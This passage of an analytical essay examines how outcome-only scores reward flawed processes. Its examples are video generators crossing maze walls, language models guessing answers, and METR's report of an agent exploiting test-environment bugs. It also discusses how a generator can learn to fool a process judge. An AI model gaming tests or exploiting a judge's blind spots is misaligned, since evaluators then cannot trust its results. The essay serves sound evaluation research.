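A process term is best suited to one form of causal failure, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. Somebody changes the measure directly without affecting the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades. Crossing a wall similarly puts the car on the square without solving the maze, but an evaluator who checks the route can withhold the credit.

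Extremal failure is harder to fix because the process judge can fail in the same way as the outcome measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that becomes biased in winds faster than it was designed for. A judge may likewise be accurate on ordinary clips and unreliable on the strange ones that heavy optimisation produces.

A process term may only shift adversarial failure from the final-answer check to the process judge. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a check on final answers can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. A process judge can tell them apart until the generator learns to fabricate steps that the judge accepts. Their survey classifies exploiting a judge's blind spots as a separate and more advanced level of reward hacking.

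Manheim and Garrabrant analyse a single measure and say in a footnote that several measures follow similar dynamics, but combining measures can create an extra problem. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a fixed weighted sum can steer training towards whichever rewards are easiest to raise or give the most frequent feedback, even if each reward is meaningful by itself. In one of its mathematical reasoning experiments, the combined reward rose while answer accuracy fell, because the model was maximising its format and length rewards. A process term that is easy to satisfy could draw training away from the outcome in the same way, so a larger process weight isn't automatically safer.

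*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) avoids relying on a single formula by training a system against a set of plausible proxies, all sufficiently correlated with the true reward. For a composite score, this could mean training against many plausible weightings of outcome and process, so that a hack that scores well under only one of them becomes less attractive. It would offer little protection against an error that every proxy in the set misses.

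### When a small penalty is enough

A small penalty can deter hacking when the generator is likely to succeed without it, because the hack then gains little. Suppose a correct ending earns 1 point, a failed attempt earns nothing, and going through the wall always reaches the goal. If a generator that stays in the corridors succeeds with probability q, hacking gains it 1 − q on average, so the expected penalty pλ must exceed 1 − q. This threshold is 0.05 for a generator that can solve 95% of mazes validly and 0.95 for one that can solve 5%.

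Small penalties should therefore work best on generators that are already good at the task. They are least effective when no valid solution is available, as with Wan2.2 on mazes too long for the clip. Partial credit for a valid but unfinished path would help in such cases. If that path earns half a point, the weak generator's threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.475. Score_PR gives some such credit, because a clip that stops partway can still pass its process questions.

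A shortcut may also be hard to learn. If learning to produce a convincing wall-crossing takes almost as much training as learning to solve mazes, the net gain from the shortcut is small, and so is the penalty needed to remove it. The shortcut also has to appear in a sampled clip before training can reinforce it. If one clip in 10,000 contains a particular shortcut, a batch of 16 clips has about a 0.16% chance of including it.

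In other cases, outcome and process improve together because they share a cause. A video model that keeps better track of where the walls are will probably produce both more valid paths and more correct endings. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, C₁₂ is then negative. If C₁₂ is minus half of C₂₂ and both tasks are still worth 1, the best rate of pay for the measured task is 1.5 instead of 0.5, so a strong outcome reward helps. Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019) similarly argue in *The fair reward problem* that rewarding people for outcomes is adequate in activities such as chess, where merit and success are highly correlated.

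However, a shared cause may not protect a score forever. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two correlated tests and a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. As those skills improve, the remaining differences in scores come increasingly from other factors, so the tests become less correlated. Once a video model tracks walls about as well as it can, further gains in its outcome score might likewise come mostly from shortcuts.

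Developers can also stop optimising before the hacking becomes serious. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern in which the true reward first rises with the proxy and then collapses, sometimes suddenly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps can be safe if the proxy contains the attributes people currently care about most and the system never wastes resources, but people then have to update the proxy before the system moves too far. In their model, if the system might waste resources, only switching it off immediately guarantees no loss.

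To stop training early, developers have to know when the true reward has started to fall. The training score can't show them this because it keeps rising, so they need a check that they don't train on, such as having people regularly watch a random sample of full clips. With such a check, a small penalty only has to keep hacking from raising the score until developers stop training.

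## How often right endings come from wrong processes

To find out how common outcome-hacking is in existing systems on a particular set of tasks, evaluators score the same outputs twice, once on the result alone and once on the result and the process together. The difference between the two scores is the share of outputs that reach the right result through a flawed process. This comparison can't show that optimisation caused the flaws, because the evaluators don't vary the training, or that a penalty would remove them.

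### Video models under a strict gate

Li and colleagues started the VIPER project with a pilot on 50 tasks from existing benchmarks, choosing ones where the process matters for the answer, such as maths problems and tracking a trajectory. Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 each made one clip per task. Veo solved 66% of the tasks when judged by the last frame, but only 30% when judged by the whole clip. Sora's score fell from 70% to 24%. About 18 of Veo's 33 apparent successes and 23 of Sora's 35 were therefore flawed.

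With so few clips, the 95% confidence interval on each of these shares extends about 17 percentage points either way, so the pilot can't establish which model has the bigger problem. Li and colleagues also chose the tasks to elicit the problem, so the rates don't apply to video tasks in general.

The full benchmark has 309 items from 16 tasks, including mazes, chess puzzles, dice rolling and physics experiments. Its gate is called process-outcome consistency, or POC@r, where r is the number of frames per second given to the process judge. The main results use one frame per second, with GPT-5 as the judge. A clip passes on outcome if at least one sampled frame shows the goal achieved, and on process if every sampled frame obeys the task's rules. The joint score is the share of clips that pass on both.

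| Generator | Outcome score | Joint score | Hacking rate | Flawed share of outcome successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 47.0% | 23.3% | 23.7% | 50% |
| Veo 3.1 | 56.1% | 20.3% | 35.8% | 64% |
| Wan 2.6 | 42.6% | 18.6% | 24.0% | 56% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 41.1% | 9.5% | 31.6% | 77% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 27.5% | 8.1% | 19.4% | 71% |
| Wan 2.2 | 26.6% | 7.7% | 18.9% | 71% |

The hacking rate is the outcome score minus the joint score. For Wan 2.2, Li and colleagues report a rate of 27.9%, which can't be right because only 26.6% of its clips reached the goal. The table instead uses the difference, 18.9%. The abstract of *Beyond the Last Frame* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the study, again gives a joint score of about 20% for leading models.

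The last column, the flawed share, is an addition to the published results, and it changes which generators look worst. HunyuanVideo has one of the lowest hacking rates mainly because it seldom reaches the goal, and a generator that never reached the goal would have a rate of zero. When HunyuanVideo does reach the goal, its process is faulty about seven times in ten. The flawed share is therefore the better guide to how far a correct ending can be trusted, and it is at least half for every generator in the table.

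The overall scores average six domains with equal weight, which favours Sora. Sora scores 58.3% on symbolic tasks, where the clip must show written reasoning, while four of the other five generators score zero. Without that domain, Sora's joint score would be 16.3% and Veo's 21.7%, so the top two would swap places.

Li and colleagues also made eight clips per task and counted a task as solved if at least one passed the gate. Veo's score rose from 20.3% to 43.2%, and Sora's from 23.3% to 58.6%. If every Veo clip had the same independent 20.3% chance of passing, eight attempts would solve 84% of the tasks. Veo must therefore solve some tasks validly quite often and others almost never. Even with a perfect judge, selecting from many clips would then help less than the maze example suggested, because the 16 clips in that example were independent.

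### Which clips overlap

A separate set of results from the same study, also at one frame per second, includes a process score for Veo and Sora, which can be used to work out how outcome and process combine within individual clips.

| | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right ending, valid process | 20.3% | 23.3% |
| Right ending, faulty process | 39.4% | 28.5% |
| No right ending, valid process | 1.5% | 7.7% |
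| Neither | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The outcome scores here, 59.7% for Veo and 51.8% for Sora, are slightly higher than in the main results, and Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. Using these scores, the flawed shares would be 66% for Veo and 55% for Sora, instead of 64% and 50%.

Veo's clips with a valid process almost always have a right ending, so its average outcome and process scores differ by 37.9 points, close to the 39.4% of clips that are flawed successes. Sora's averages differ by only 20.8 points, although 28.5% of its clips are flawed successes, because another 7.7% have a valid process without a right ending and offset part of the difference. The gap between averages therefore understates the share of flawed successes in this data, though by far less than in the earlier example with a reasoning gap of zero.

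### What counts as a process error

Some of the flawed successes in VIPER are less serious than a car going through a wall. Li and colleagues describe a "stop failure", in which a generator completes the task early and then keeps changing the picture because the clip has a fixed length. In a chess puzzle, for example, the generator may make the right move in a second or two and then go on moving pieces. Such a clip can still pass on outcome, since one correct frame is enough, but it fails on process. Generators also alter backgrounds or add unrelated objects. These are errors, but they don't help the generator reach the goal.

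Li and colleagues don't report how many of the flawed successes involve a real shortcut, so the 64% for Veo is an upper limit on the rate of shortcuts, at least by this judge's standards. A developer would need the breakdown before choosing a penalty, because a penalty on wall-crossings wouldn't stop a generator from solving the maze and then repainting it.

WorldReasonBench uses a much less strict measure. For each generator, Wu and colleagues report the ratio of the process score, s_dyn, to question accuracy, Acc_QA. The ratio is 0.71 to 0.91 for the closed models and 0.54 to 0.63 for the open-source ones.

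Given these ratios and the exponent of 0.2 in Score_PR, the penalty removes about 2% of accuracy for Veo 3.1-Fast, 7% for Wan2.6, and 9% to 12% for the open-source models.

VIPER's gate lowers Veo 3.1's outcome score by 64%, while WorldReasonBench's Score_PR lowers the accuracy of the model's faster version by 2%. The tasks differ, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but much of the difference comes from the scoring. One bad frame fails a whole clip in VIPER, whereas a clip in WorldReasonBench loses credit only on the questions that frame affects.

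The two benchmarks also rank the leading generators' processes differently. Veo 3.1-Fast has the best ratio in WorldReasonBench, but Veo 3.1 has a higher flawed share in VIPER than Sora or Wan 2.6. Wan 2.6 has the worst ratio of any closed model in WorldReasonBench but the second-lowest flawed share in VIPER, so neither number should be treated as a fixed property of the generator.

### Later video benchmarks

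More recent benchmarks also find weak processes, though their main scores don't isolate flawed successes. *MME-CoF-Pro* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps a correct clip must contain and measures the share a generator completes. A language model drafted the steps for each of the 303 samples, and people corrected them in three rounds. Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 scored highest of the seven generators, completing 56% and 50% of the steps.

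These averages include partial credit, so a clip with three of its four steps scores 75% even if the missing step is the one that makes the ending legitimate. An average of 56% still means that at least about 44% of the clips lack one or more steps, and the actual share could be much higher. Qi and colleagues don't score the endings separately, so their results don't show how many incomplete clips looked successful.

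Qi and colleagues also find no clear correlation between the step score and visual quality, so smooth, stable footage is poor evidence of a valid process. In the category that tests attention to small visual details, Kling-v2.1 has the highest average quality of the seven generators, 72.3%, but completes only 2% of the required steps.

*VGI-Bench* has 27 tasks and multiplies a score for completing the goal by a score for following the rules. Seedance 2.0 scores highest, with 51.0 out of 100, ahead of MiniMax-H3 (44.4), Kling 3.0 (44.0), Veo 3.1 (32.0) and Wan 2.2 (21.6). On rule-based puzzles, Veo 3.1's score falls from 31.8 at the easy level to 13.5 at the hard one.

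Multiplying the goal score by the rule score can still give a high result to a clip that breaks a rule. Each rule scores 1/(x + 1), where x is the number of violations, and the rule score is the average over the rules. If a task has five rules and a clip reaches the goal after going through one wall, four rules score 1 and the fifth scores 0.5, so the clip scores 0.9. A hundred wall-crossings would still leave it with about 0.8, because it breaks none of the other four rules. The benchmark also has a strict success rate, which is much closer to VIPER's gate because it counts a clip only if it is perfect on both the goal and the rules.

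The 51.0 also depends on how the developers picked the tasks. They accepted a task only if at least one leading video model solved a trial example and at least one failed. This makes the benchmark good at separating current models, but its scores don't measure how often video models solve visual problems in general.

### Shortcuts to correct answers in science

The most detailed count for language models comes from Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and looked for correct answers reached by a shortcut. In a shortcut, the model guesses, searches or recalls at the step that was supposed to require a derivation.

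Ren and colleagues give the example of a chemistry problem that asks for the identity of a thallium salt. The model picks thallium sulphate from memory, checks that its metal content matches the 81% in the question, and stops. It never works out the metal content of the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so it hasn't ruled them out. The answer is correct, and every calculation shown may be correct too. Ren and colleagues would have accepted the solution if the model had first derived a constraint from the data and then eliminated the rivals, because they don't count trying candidates as a shortcut in itself.

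To build a judge, Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions as shortcuts or clean, with one expert per solution. The experts labelled 35.2% as shortcuts, but this isn't an estimate of prevalence, because the sample deliberately included extra solutions that an automatic auditor had flagged. They used 180 of the labelled solutions to refine the instructions for a panel of three language models, and tested the panel on the other 120. The panel decides by majority, but a model doesn't vote on its own solutions, and the other two must then agree.

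The panel flagged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of correct answers. The top figure is a little misleading because Ren and colleagues included GPT-4.1 as a deliberately weak reference, and it answered only 10% of the problems correctly. The rate was 28.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and between 8% and 24% for the other nine models.

Counting shortcuts as failures changes the ranking of the top models. GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy, 48.1%, but only 38.0% of its answers are both correct and free of shortcuts. Kimi-K3 drops from 46.9% to 41.7% and Gemini from 44.0% to 40.4%, which puts both ahead of GPT-5.5. Gemini's position may be partly due to the voting rule, since flagging one of its solutions takes two votes out of two instead of two out of three.

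The panel flagged solutions more often on harder problems. Across all solutions, right and wrong, it flagged 2.2% on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The easy set excludes the weaker models, which exaggerates the increase. With only the strongest version of each model family, the rate still rises steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% and 26.3%. A single prevalence figure for language models therefore means very little without the task set.

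### How reliable the shortcut count is

The panel agrees with the experts on 75.4% of the labelled solutions. It misses 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flags 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, because the panel's misses outnumber its false flags.

That conclusion follows only if more than about 30% of solutions are shortcuts, because below that level the same error rates produce more false alarms than misses. If 10% were shortcuts, the panel would flag about 21% of solutions. The panel flagged only 2.2% of the easy solutions, so its error rates must be lower on some problems, and rates measured on one set don't carry over exactly to another.

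Ren and colleagues have better evidence of undercounting. They use the expert labels to correct the verdicts of their first automatic auditor, which raises the estimate for the three strongest models from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. This correction is sound in principle, but it covers correct and incorrect answers together. The figure that matters for outcome-hacking is the share of correct answers that came from shortcuts, and it could still be too high or too low.

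The definition is also debatable in some cases. In another example from Ren and colleagues, a problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. The model takes the sixth root, tests nearby numbers for primality and multiplies candidates until the product matches. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because it replaces a number-theoretic derivation with a search. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves that the answer is correct, and a mathematician could reasonably consider this a complete solution.

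The share of correct answers with a faulty process depends heavily on which kind of fault is counted. Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker, which looks for individual mistakes, on 226 correct solutions from the audit. It found a mistake in 53% of the solutions without shortcuts, and found none in about 15% of those with shortcuts. Mistakes and shortcuts can therefore occur separately, so an evaluator who wants to penalise both would need two checks.

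Mathematical proofs are the clearest case for checking every step, because a proof with a gap doesn't establish its conclusion. According to Ren and colleagues, the *IneqMath* study of inequality problems found that top models' accuracy drops substantially when graders check the reasoning as well as the answer. They also cite studies in which experts graded competition proofs and found broken logic and unjustified assumptions, even from models that do well on final answers. VIPER scores also fall sharply once the judge looks at the whole clip.

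### An agent whose score depends on the rule

The result of an agent evaluation can depend mostly on how evaluators treat flawed successes. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

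METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent setup. METR's post doesn't give the rate, but it gives the time horizon under three ways of treating the cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
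|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the runs as failures amounts to a gate, while counting them as successes amounts to an outcome score. The choice changes the time-horizon estimate by a factor of at least 24. A time horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. Reclassifying a few runs on long tasks can therefore change the estimate greatly, so the size of the change doesn't mean that the model cheated in nearly every run.

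Discarding the runs assumes that the remaining runs are representative. METR found that it also left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting the runs as failures gives 11.3 hours, which may be too low an estimate of capability because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. That figure may still be the right score for the work the model did.

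METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the general trend, it judged that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors. OpenAI supplied some of those results and had the right to review the post, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR also thinks the prompts in its agent setup and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If so, even a perfectly measured cheating rate would reflect the test setup as well as the model.

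### Whether training on outcomes is the cause

Ren and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts in their audit come from how language models are trained. Developers often use reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, where the reward depends only on whether the final answer matches. A guess that might be right is then always better than giving up, and a correct guess gets the same reward as a correct derivation. If this is the cause, they argue, developers should penalise errors in the process during training. This is a conjecture, and they didn't run the controlled training experiment needed to test it.

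The study's comparison of successive model versions doesn't fit the simplest form of the conjecture, that more training on final answers leads to more shortcuts. On a shared set of hard problems, the shortcut rate fell from 49.5% in GPT-5.1 to 37.0% in GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. Newer models have probably had more training on final answers, though the study doesn't document this. If so, that training doesn't reliably increase shortcuts. But developers change many things between versions, and some may already penalise poor reasoning, so the comparison doesn't rule out the conjecture.

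Difficulty may explain much of the pattern. When models fail to solve a problem cleanly, the weaker ones take shortcuts more often. GPT-4.1 does so 64% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 24%. This follows from the incentive argument, since a shortcut gains most when honest success is unlikely. We would also expect it from a model that has simply learned from human writing that people guess when they are stuck.

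The format of the answer may also matter. Shortcut rates range from 16% on PHYBench, a physics benchmark, to 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, even though the physics problems are also very hard. Ren and colleagues propose that a whole number is easier to guess and check than a formula, but they treat the pattern as only suggestive.

For video models, there is even less reason to assume that optimisation for outcomes is responsible. VIPER contains no evidence that anyone trained Veo or Sora to reach the end of a maze. Developers built video models mainly to produce attractive and realistic footage. A generator that has learned how objects usually look, but not that walls block them, could produce the same flawed clips without any reward for reaching the end. If so, VIPER's hacking rates would reflect mismeasurement by last-frame scores rather than Goodhart's law.

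Image style may also contribute. *VGI-Bench* found in controlled comparisons that line drawings and other abstract pictures led to more rule-breaking than realistic versions of the same kind of task. Several VIPER tasks, including its mazes, use simple computer-drawn images, so some of the process errors there may reflect an unfamiliar image style more than poor reasoning.

### What happens when evaluators state the rules

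A generator might break a rule because its instructions left the rule out. Li and colleagues tested this by adding the process constraints to Veo's instructions. The joint score rose only from 20.3% to 22.7%. Structured tasks such as mazes and chess improved from 20.0% to 31.3%, but planning tasks got slightly worse, from 41.0% to 37.6%. Missing instructions therefore account for some of the errors in structured tasks and very few elsewhere.

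Describing the steps affects some scores more than describing the rules does. In WorldReasonBench, explicit hints about how the scene should change raised question accuracy by 10 to 15 points in the generators that Wu and colleagues tested. They report this gain only for overall accuracy, so some of it may come from the endings. In MME-CoF-Pro, text hints raised Sora's step score on visual details from 40.3% to 68.1% but made almost no difference to Veo on robot manipulation. Qi and colleagues warn that such gains are often superficial because the clips look more correct but contain invented or inconsistent steps.

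Ren and colleagues tried something closer to a penalty by telling three language models that shortcuts would earn no credit and allowing them to decline a problem they couldn't solve rigorously. The table shows results for two versions of the prompt on 1,008 solutions to hard problems. The "guardrail" prompt explains the grading rule and permits exhaustive search where it is the intended method. The "pre-commit" prompt also requires the model to name its method in advance and mark each key step as derived or guessed.

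| Prompt | Correct and clean | Correct by a shortcut | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.7% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Guardrail | 35.1% | 4.7% | 13.1% |
| Pre-commit | 31.3% | 2.0% | 22.5% |

The guardrail prompt removed nearly a third of the credited shortcuts without reducing clean solutions. The pre-commit prompt removed about 70% of them, but clean solutions fell by 3.4 points, which is two-fifths of the total loss in accuracy. Ren and colleagues take the results to mean that the models mostly couldn't have derived the answers they had reached by shortcuts. This is plausible for the hardest problems. On competition mathematics, however, one of their prompts raised the share of clean correct answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models replaced at least some shortcuts with proper derivations when they were able to solve the problems.

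The same panel produced these figures and the original counts, and the prompts draw on the same expert judgements as the panel's instructions. The prompts may therefore have made some solutions look derived when they weren't. A prompt also affects only the solution at hand, whereas training can reward a model over thousands of rounds for whatever the panel misses. The results therefore give limited guidance on what would happen if developers built the same rule into training.

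## Whether the penalised score ranks generators better

Evaluators can check a composite score by comparing its ranking of existing generators with a human ranking, which doesn't require training a model. Wu and colleagues did this for Score_PR with ten generators. The ranking has eleven entries because Sora 2 appears twice, with 8-second and 12-second clips.

Fifteen trained annotators rated clips from 1 to 5 on reasoning quality, temporal consistency and visual aesthetics. At least two people rated each clip, and at least four if the first ratings were far apart. Wu and colleagues combined the three ratings with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. They then paired clips made for the same case and counted the one with the higher combined rating as the winner, or called a tie if the difference was below 0.1. They dropped most of the very lopsided pairs, which left 5,969. No annotator chose directly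 between two clips, so these "preferences" are differences between separate ratings.

Wu and colleagues calculated Elo ratings from the pairs. In this system, which comes from chess, the difference between two entries' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Seedance 2.0 came first with 1471 points, and LTX2.3, an open-source model, came last with 587. Some adjacent models have very close ratings. Veo 3.1-Fast leads Kling by 13 points, so it should win about 52% of their comparisons, excluding ties.

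Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the orders are identical, near 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n entries without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of D²) / (n³ − n)

where D is the difference between an entry's ranks in the two lists. With eleven entries, n³ − n is 1,320. The table shows how well each score's ranking agrees with the human Elo ranking. The last column follows from the correlations.

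| Score used for the ranking | ρ with human Elo | Sum of D² |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 0.927 | 16 |
| Process exponent 0.1 | 0.945 | 12 |
| Process exponent 0.2 (Score_PR) | 0.955 | 10 |
| Process exponent 0.3 | 0.936 | 14 |
| Process exponent 0.5 | 0.918 | 18 |
| Process score s_dyn alone | 0.827 | 38 |
| Minimum of accuracy and s_dyn | 0.827 | 38 |

The last two rows are the same because every entry's process score is lower than its accuracy, so the minimum is always the process score.

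Wu and colleagues also had a vision-language model compare clips two at a time. They report a correlation of 0.804 for its ranking, although the ranks they list give 0.764. The model ranked the two Sora entries first and second, while people ranked them fifth and sixth. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the model was given eight frames of every clip regardless of length, which made Sora's longer clips seem to contain more events. Plain question accuracy, which uses four frames per second, already avoids most of this error. Score_PR's lead over the pairwise judge is therefore weak evidence for the penalty, and the relevant comparison is between Score_PR and plain question accuracy (0.955 against 0.927).

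### An advantage of two pairs

The eleven entries form 55 pairs. Accuracy alone ranks six of these pairs in the opposite order from people, and Score_PR ranks four that way. The penalty's whole measured benefit comes from two neighbouring pairs, Kling with Wan2.6 and Wan2.2-14B with LongCat-Video, which Score_PR puts in the same order as people by margins of 0.3 and 0.1 points.

These margins are much smaller than the confidence intervals, which extend about six points either way with only 80 shared cases. When Wu and colleagues resampled the cases 2,000 times, sixth was the most common rank for both Kling and Wan2.6. People also show only a slight preference within each pair. Based on the Elo ratings, Kling should win about 54% of its untied comparisons with Wan2.6, and Wan2.2-14B about 57% of those with LongCat-Video.

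In the paper's table, Score_PR ranks seven of the eleven entries differently from the human order. Six are off by one rank and the 8-second Sora entry is off by two, although the main text says the orders match "up to a single one-rank swap". The agreement is still good, but a correlation of 0.955 from eleven entries has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.99 by the usual approximation.

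A high correlation is also easier to get here than it looks, because the six closed-source entries are far ahead of the five open-source ones in both the human ranking and accuracy. A score that separated the two groups correctly and then ordered each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.75. In the resampling, the two groups never swapped places, and Seedance 2.0 came first 89% of the time, so Wu and colleagues treat the other closed-source entries as tied, and likewise most of the open-source ones. Plain accuracy gives the same two groups and the same leader.

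Other results in the same paper favour accuracy without the penalty. Wu and colleagues scored the eleven entries in a separate run to choose a frame rate, and this run gave somewhat different accuracies. Ranking the entries by accuracy in that run, at the same four frames per second, gives a correlation of 0.973. Recalculating Score_PR from the run's phase scores gives 0.945, because the penalty moves the 8-second Sora entry ahead of Veo. This suggests that a difference of this size can change sign from one set of clips to another. It isn't good evidence that the penalty makes rankings worse, because the 80-case comparison is better controlled, with every generator getting the same cases.

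### The choice of exponent

Wu and colleagues found that 0.2 gave the highest correlation of the process exponents they tried, and they call their setting an empirical optimum. But they compared the exponents on the same eleven entries they used to validate the score. The best of several settings on one small sample will usually do somewhat worse on new data. A cleaner test would be to fix the exponent and then score generators that were not in the comparison.

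This doesn't mean they tuned the score to get a good result, since they chose the exponent mainly to keep the score easy to interpret. They also say they would rather report the remaining process information separately, as the ratio of s_dyn to accuracy, than adjust the headline weights to raise rank correlation. That seems sensible, since the ratio shows directly how weak a generator's process is.

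They also argue that the score is stable. As the process exponent goes from 0 to 0.5, the correlation stays between 0.918 and 0.955, and the arithmetic means of accuracy and process that they tried fall in the same range. This is an advantage for a leaderboard, because a reader who would have chosen a slightly different weight gets almost the same ranking.

However, this stability also means that we can't use the human data to decide how large the penalty should be. Raising the exponent from 0.2 to 0.3 changes which of the fictional generators H and B wins, with very different implications for what a developer should improve. But among the eleven real entries, the same change puts only one more pair in the wrong order.

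### What the human ranking rewards

Even a large and reliable difference in correlation would show only that the penalty brings the ranking closer to the annotators' ratings. Reasoning has the largest weight in their combined rating, but consistency and aesthetics together make up 60%. A clip with slightly worse reasoning can therefore win a comparison on its appearance.

Wu and colleagues tested 231 combinations of weights for a second automatic score, in which a model rates each clip on the same three dimensions as the annotators. With the annotators' weights, the score's ranking has a correlation of 0.973 with the human Elo ranking. The correlation is 0.982 when ranking by the automatic reasoning rating alone or the aesthetics rating alone, but 0.809 for consistency alone. One combination, with almost no weight on consistency, reproduces the human order exactly.

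An aesthetics rating therefore ranks these entries slightly better than Score_PR does, although it includes no questions about the order of events or their causes and would be a poor measure of whether a car found its way through a maze. The rating also penalises implausible motion, so it doesn't depend only on how a clip looks.

The annotators' reasoning ratings, averaged over all of each entry's clips, also put the eleven entries in exactly the Elo order, and their aesthetics ratings differ only in swapping Veo and Kling. Dropping aesthetics and consistency from the yardstick would therefore hardly change the result. Among these generators, the ones that reason better also make better-looking videos, so a ranking of their averages can't separate the two qualities.

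The human Elo ranking also doesn't follow process more closely than static content. Its correlation with the process score alone is 0.827, while its correlation with the outcome score alone would be roughly 0.85 to 0.90, estimated from the published accuracies and process ratios. Agreement with this ranking therefore can't show that Score_PR isolates process, or that the penalty identifies generators that hack outcomes.

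A more direct test would hold the ending constant. Evaluators could take pairs of clips that both reach the red square, one by a valid route and one through a wall, and check how often the valid clip scores higher. For a whole generator, they could ask annotators to label only the steps, then compare the generator's score with the share of its correct endings that were reached validly. Wu and colleagues report neither comparison.

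### What a process score adds to the outcome

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, come closer to a test of this kind. They ask whether a process score predicts anything useful once an evaluator knows an agent's visible result and how much the work cost. If it doesn't, adding the score to a composite only repeats information the evaluator already has.

In the experiment, an AI agent gets a software repository containing a bug and has to write a regression test, a small program that should fail while the bug is present and pass once someone fixes it. The agent can run its test on the buggy code, but it never sees the fix. Three open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, made 1,255 attempts at 158 tasks from seven repositories.

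The visible result is what happens when the submitted test runs on the buggy code. The test should fail, but it may pass or not run. Yan and colleagues then run it on code with the real fix, which neither the agent nor the process judge has seen. The test counts as useful only if it now passes, gives the same result in a repeat run, and still fails when an unrelated change replaces the fix.

Failing on the buggy code is a poor indicator that a test is useful. Of the 722 tests that failed, only 28.8% were useful. Most of the others failed for reasons unrelated to the bug.

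The process judge is a language model that reads the record of an attempt and rates it from 1 to 5 on five questions, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug and whether the test is specific to it. The process score is the average of these ratings. Yan and colleagues predict whether a test is useful from the visible result and cost, with and without this score, and check the predictions on repositories they didn't use to fit the statistical model. They measure accuracy by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen useful test gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen useless one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

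The visible result and cost alone give an AUC of 0.826. The largest Qwen judge, with 32 billion parameters, raises this to 0.876, a gain of 0.050 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.095). The table shows the gains from other judges, including two from Google's Gemma family, and from three published metrics for agents.

| Judge or metric | AUC alone | Gain over visible result and cost |
|---|---|---|
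| Qwen3-4B | 0.642 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.676 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.665 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning first | 0.700 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.728 | 0.050 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.556 | 0.003 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.717 | 0.049 |
| MCP-Bench | 0.749 | 0.053 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.718 | 0.034 |
| TRACE | 0.575 | −0.006 |

The confidence intervals for the four smaller Qwen judges all include zero. The 32-billion-parameter judge outperforms each of them by 0.027 to 0.036 on the same attempts, so the difference between judges is probably real. Letting the 14-billion-parameter judge reason before scoring makes it better at spotting useful tests on its own, but doesn't increase what it adds to the visible result and cost. MCP-Bench and Agent-as-a-Judge, which assess what the submitted work does, recover much or all of the gain. TRACE, which rates efficiency, hallucination and adaptivity, adds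 nothing.

When Yan and colleagues add eight variables to the baseline, including how many files the agent read and how often it ran its test, the judge's gain in AUC falls from 0.050 to 0.020. They think this happens because simple counts can replace most of the judge's contribution, but their figures don't support this explanation very well. The counts raise the baseline AUC only from 0.826 to 0.827. The gain shrinks mainly because adding the counts to the model that includes the judge's score lowers its AUC from 0.876 to 0.847. Perhaps the counts mean different things in different repositories, so what the model learns from them transfers badly.

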